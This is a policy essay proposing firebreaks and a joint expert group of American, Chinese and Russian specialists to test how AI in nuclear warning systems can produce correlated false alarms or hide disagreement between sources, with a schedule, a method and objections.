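Engineers can build the first kind of firebreak with existing equipment. Pravda.Ru mentions proposals for data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical optical version has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send a message back. A state could use one to bring intelligence into a command centre, where a human operator would have to act on it. It could also require two people with mechanical keys to authorise a launch.

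But a data diode would have let the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 through, because a warning travels in the permitted direction. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, again warns about AI that shapes what commanders believe without controlling any weapon. The second firebreak, the ban on AI in target selection, addresses part of this danger, but a physical barrier cannot enforce it because it is a rule about how people use software.

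Kimball proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools in their command systems, and on their precautions, to a standing group of governmental experts that could also consider further limits. In Arms Control Today two months later, he called for technical talks on firebreaks and for independent audits, but he did not say who the auditors would be. Outsiders with security clearances could audit their own country's systems, as the American fail-safe reviewers did. A foreign auditor would need access that no nuclear-armed state has offered.

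The Arms Control Association published two more articles on the subject in November 2026. One of them, *AI and Nuclear Command*, proposes cooperative security agreements to make human launch authority meaningful.

### Five ways to bring experts in

Experts could serve as advisers inside national delegations, as invited briefers, in a track 2 group that reports to officials, in a joint scientific group appointed by the governments, or on a standing panel. The ratings below are judgements based on how similar arrangements have worked.

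| Form | Access | Independence | Speed | Acceptability to nuclear-armed states | Usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser in a delegation | Secret material, if the adviser has clearance | Low | Days | High | Advice on wording, for one side |
| Invited briefer | Public sources | Fairly high, though the hosts choose the speaker | Weeks | High | An explanation that all sides hear |
| Track 2 group | Public sources and informal talks with officials | Varies with members and funding | Months | Fairly high, because governments can disown it | Draft definitions, tests and proposals |
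| Joint scientific group | Surrogates, and whatever governments choose to share | Mixed, because governments choose most members | About a year | Uncertain | Test results that members from rival states have signed |
| Standing panel | Mostly public sources | High with open selection, lower if governments nominate | Several years to set up and report | Low | Regular reports and a shared record |

Suppose American and Chinese officials are drafting a promise to keep two independent warning channels, and have to decide what "independent" means. An American adviser could tell the American delegation the same day that two classifiers trained on the same simulated launches may make the same mistakes. If the Americans put this point in their draft, the Chinese delegation might suspect a trick. A briefer could explain the problem to both delegations at once, but would leave before the drafting began.

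A track 2 group could write several definitions and let officials choose one, or none. Its members could also test which definition best prevents shared errors, but governments would not have to read the results. A joint group could run the same test with the governments' approval, and each delegation would have a colleague who could vouch for the method. A standing panel could revise the definition as AI changed, but it would first have to be set up, and a new panel can take years to report. The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war will report in 2027, about four years after scientists recommended a study.

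Advisers and briefers could start soonest, because they need no new agreement between rivals. They would be enough when delegations only need a technical point explained. A joint group makes sense only when the delegations disagree about something that a test could settle. If governments will not appoint one, a track 2 group is the best substitute. A standing panel looks premature, because the nuclear-armed states have not yet agreed on what it should study.

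### An illustration: a joint group for one year

The following arrangement is an illustration with invented details. No government has proposed it.

The group would report to the dialogue on nuclear risks that China, Russia and the United States promised in Shenzhen. The P5 Process could host a version with British and French members. If neither hosted the group, the new American-Chinese dialogue on AI could host a smaller version. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), American officials proposed that dialogue partly so that the two countries could notify each other of security incidents involving AI.

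**Mandate.** The three governments would ask the group to use surrogate systems to find out how AI can weaken the checks on a nuclear warning. The group would also write tests that each government could run privately on its own systems. Its members would not request secret information, inspect real systems or judge whether a state had kept a promise. The governments would decide how much risk was acceptable.

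There would be twelve members. Each government would name a machine-learning researcher, a person who had worked in a warning or command centre, and a specialist in how people use automated systems. The researcher could not work for a ministry, the armed forces or a weapons laboratory. Science academies in countries without nuclear weapons would nominate candidates for the other three places. The governments would jointly choose one of these candidates as chair, and the chair would choose the other two. Each government could reject one candidate without giving a reason, but not the replacement, so no government could keep a place empty.

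Members from countries without nuclear weapons would make the findings more credible in other countries, but would not satisfy every critic. The October SIPRI paper reports that some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control because it may seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI companies could supply models and answer questions. Their employees would not sign the findings, which could affect sales.

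The first question is how often a second classifier repeats the first one's false alarms. Each country would build its own simulator of missile launches and harmless events. In the first test, a satellite classifier would learn from the American simulator and a radar classifier from the Chinese one. In the second, both would learn from the American simulator. The group would then test both pairs on ten million harmless events from the Russian simulator, which none of the classifiers had learned from.

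If the first classifier wrongly raised an alarm for one event in a thousand, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the second classifier repeated 100 of them, the overlap would be 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points, which is clearly above the 0.1% expected of independent classifiers with this error rate. The countries could then swap the simulators' roles to see whether the result held. All three simulators might still leave out the same rare event, so even a very low overlap would not prove that a real system was safe.

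**Question 2. How often do people accept a false alarm, and does checking the sensor data help?** Sixty retired officers and cadets from the three countries would work in a mock warning centre. Each would see ten false alarms among other alerts, five with the unprocessed sensor data and five without. They would have two minutes for some alarms and six for others.

This would give 600 decisions about false alarms. If the participants accepted 30% of the false alarms without the data and 20% with it, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The percentages would be less reliable, because people who see dozens of alerts in a day may be more suspicious than an officer who sees a serious one once in a career. Negotiators should therefore pay more attention to the difference than to either percentage.

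**Question 3: Does a language model's summary hide disagreement between sources?** This question addresses Shanahan's concern about the information that reaches commanders. The group would write 200 sets of invented intelligence reports, and in half of them one report would contradict the others. An American and a Chinese model would summarise each set, and readers would check whether any contradiction was still visible. If a model left out ten of the 100 contradictions, its true omission rate on such material would probably be between 5% and 18%.

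| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The governments agree on the mandate and members. Each tells the chair privately which results would lead it to change something. |
| 3–4 | The members agree on the tests and publish the plan before collecting any results. |
| 5–7 | Engineers build the simulators and the mock warning centre in a country without nuclear weapons. |
| 8–9 | The group runs the tests. |
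| 10 | Each national team repeats tests that another team has run. |
| 11 | The governments have 30 days to ask the group to withhold sensitive details. |
| 12 | The group briefs officials from all three countries together and publishes its report. |

This schedule is tight, given that the OPCW's working group on AI needed about 15 months for a report and did not have to build anything. If the engineers fell behind, the group could report on the language models first, because testing them does not require the simulators or the mock centre.

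The report's main text would be at most ten pages, with the code and full results in an annex. For each question, it would describe the test, the result, the uncertainty and any disagreement between members, with each objection under the member's name. One result might be that classifiers with a shared simulator repeated 20% of each other's false alarms, compared with 2% for those with separate simulators.

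Officials could turn such a finding into a promise by each state to keep two warning channels whose software was trained on separate data. This would be more precise than a promise of "human control", and a government's own engineers would know how to carry it out.

### Objections to the joint group

A government might refuse to take part because it does not want to discuss NC3 at all. Russia's reported reluctance when the United States sought a joint P5 commitment to human control, which Su and colleagues noted in March 2025, is good evidence for this objection. But both countries have since addressed human control in their national reports for the 2026 NPT conference, which Kimball quotes. Russia described human judgement as decisive in nuclear matters, and the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions.

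The group would work only on surrogates and would not ask to see either government's real systems, but officials might still fear that a first study would lead to such requests. The mandate's written limits would reduce this fear but probably not remove it. A government could also suspend the group over an unrelated dispute, as China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Members still free to meet could then continue as a track 2 group with the same simulators, but they would lose their official audience.

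Nobody could check whether a state had kept a promise about its warning software. Su and colleagues consider the necessary access "practically impossible", even when states cooperate. The group could not change this, and its results would matter only where a government had its own reasons to act on them. Preventing false alarms is one such reason, because a state that launches by mistake can expect retaliation.

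That reasoning does not cover uses of AI that promise a military advantage. A state that believed a language model helped it choose targets faster could keep using it and deny doing so. War on the Rocks treats the American-Chinese dialogue as a confidence-building measure because the dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement. The joint group would have the same limits, so it could help honest governments avoid accidents but would not catch a government that lied about its use of AI.

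A company could also replace a tested language model before the group reports in month 12. The group could rerun its test on each new model within days, but it would have to keep some of its invented reports secret, because a developer could train a model on the published ones and make it look better than it was. The test for shared errors would stay useful longer, because it works on any pair of classifiers.

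This would fit the two levels of rules that SIPRI's March paper recommends. Governments would agree on general principles that change slowly, and add frequently revised technical measures for particular systems. A promise about separate training data might last for many years, while the test for compliance changed with the software.

The hardest objection to answer is that publishing a surrogate classifier's weakness helps attackers, since real classifiers may share it. Withholding the details from the public would not be enough, because all three governments would still receive them and are the most likely to use them against one another.

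The group could avoid much of this danger by studying only false alarms in detail. It would still have to report how many simulated attacks the classifiers missed, because a classifier that never raised an alarm would have a perfect record on false alarms. But it would not record which attacks were missed. None of the three governments would normally want to cause a false alarm in another's system. Terrorists or another state might, so the group should not publish the inputs that caused the false alarms.

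Under these limits, outsiders could rerun the tests with their own simulated events but could not check every published result. The group would also learn little about missed attacks, which worry military planners at least as much as false alarms do. Some risk would remain, because the members would know more than they published and their governments might ask them about it.
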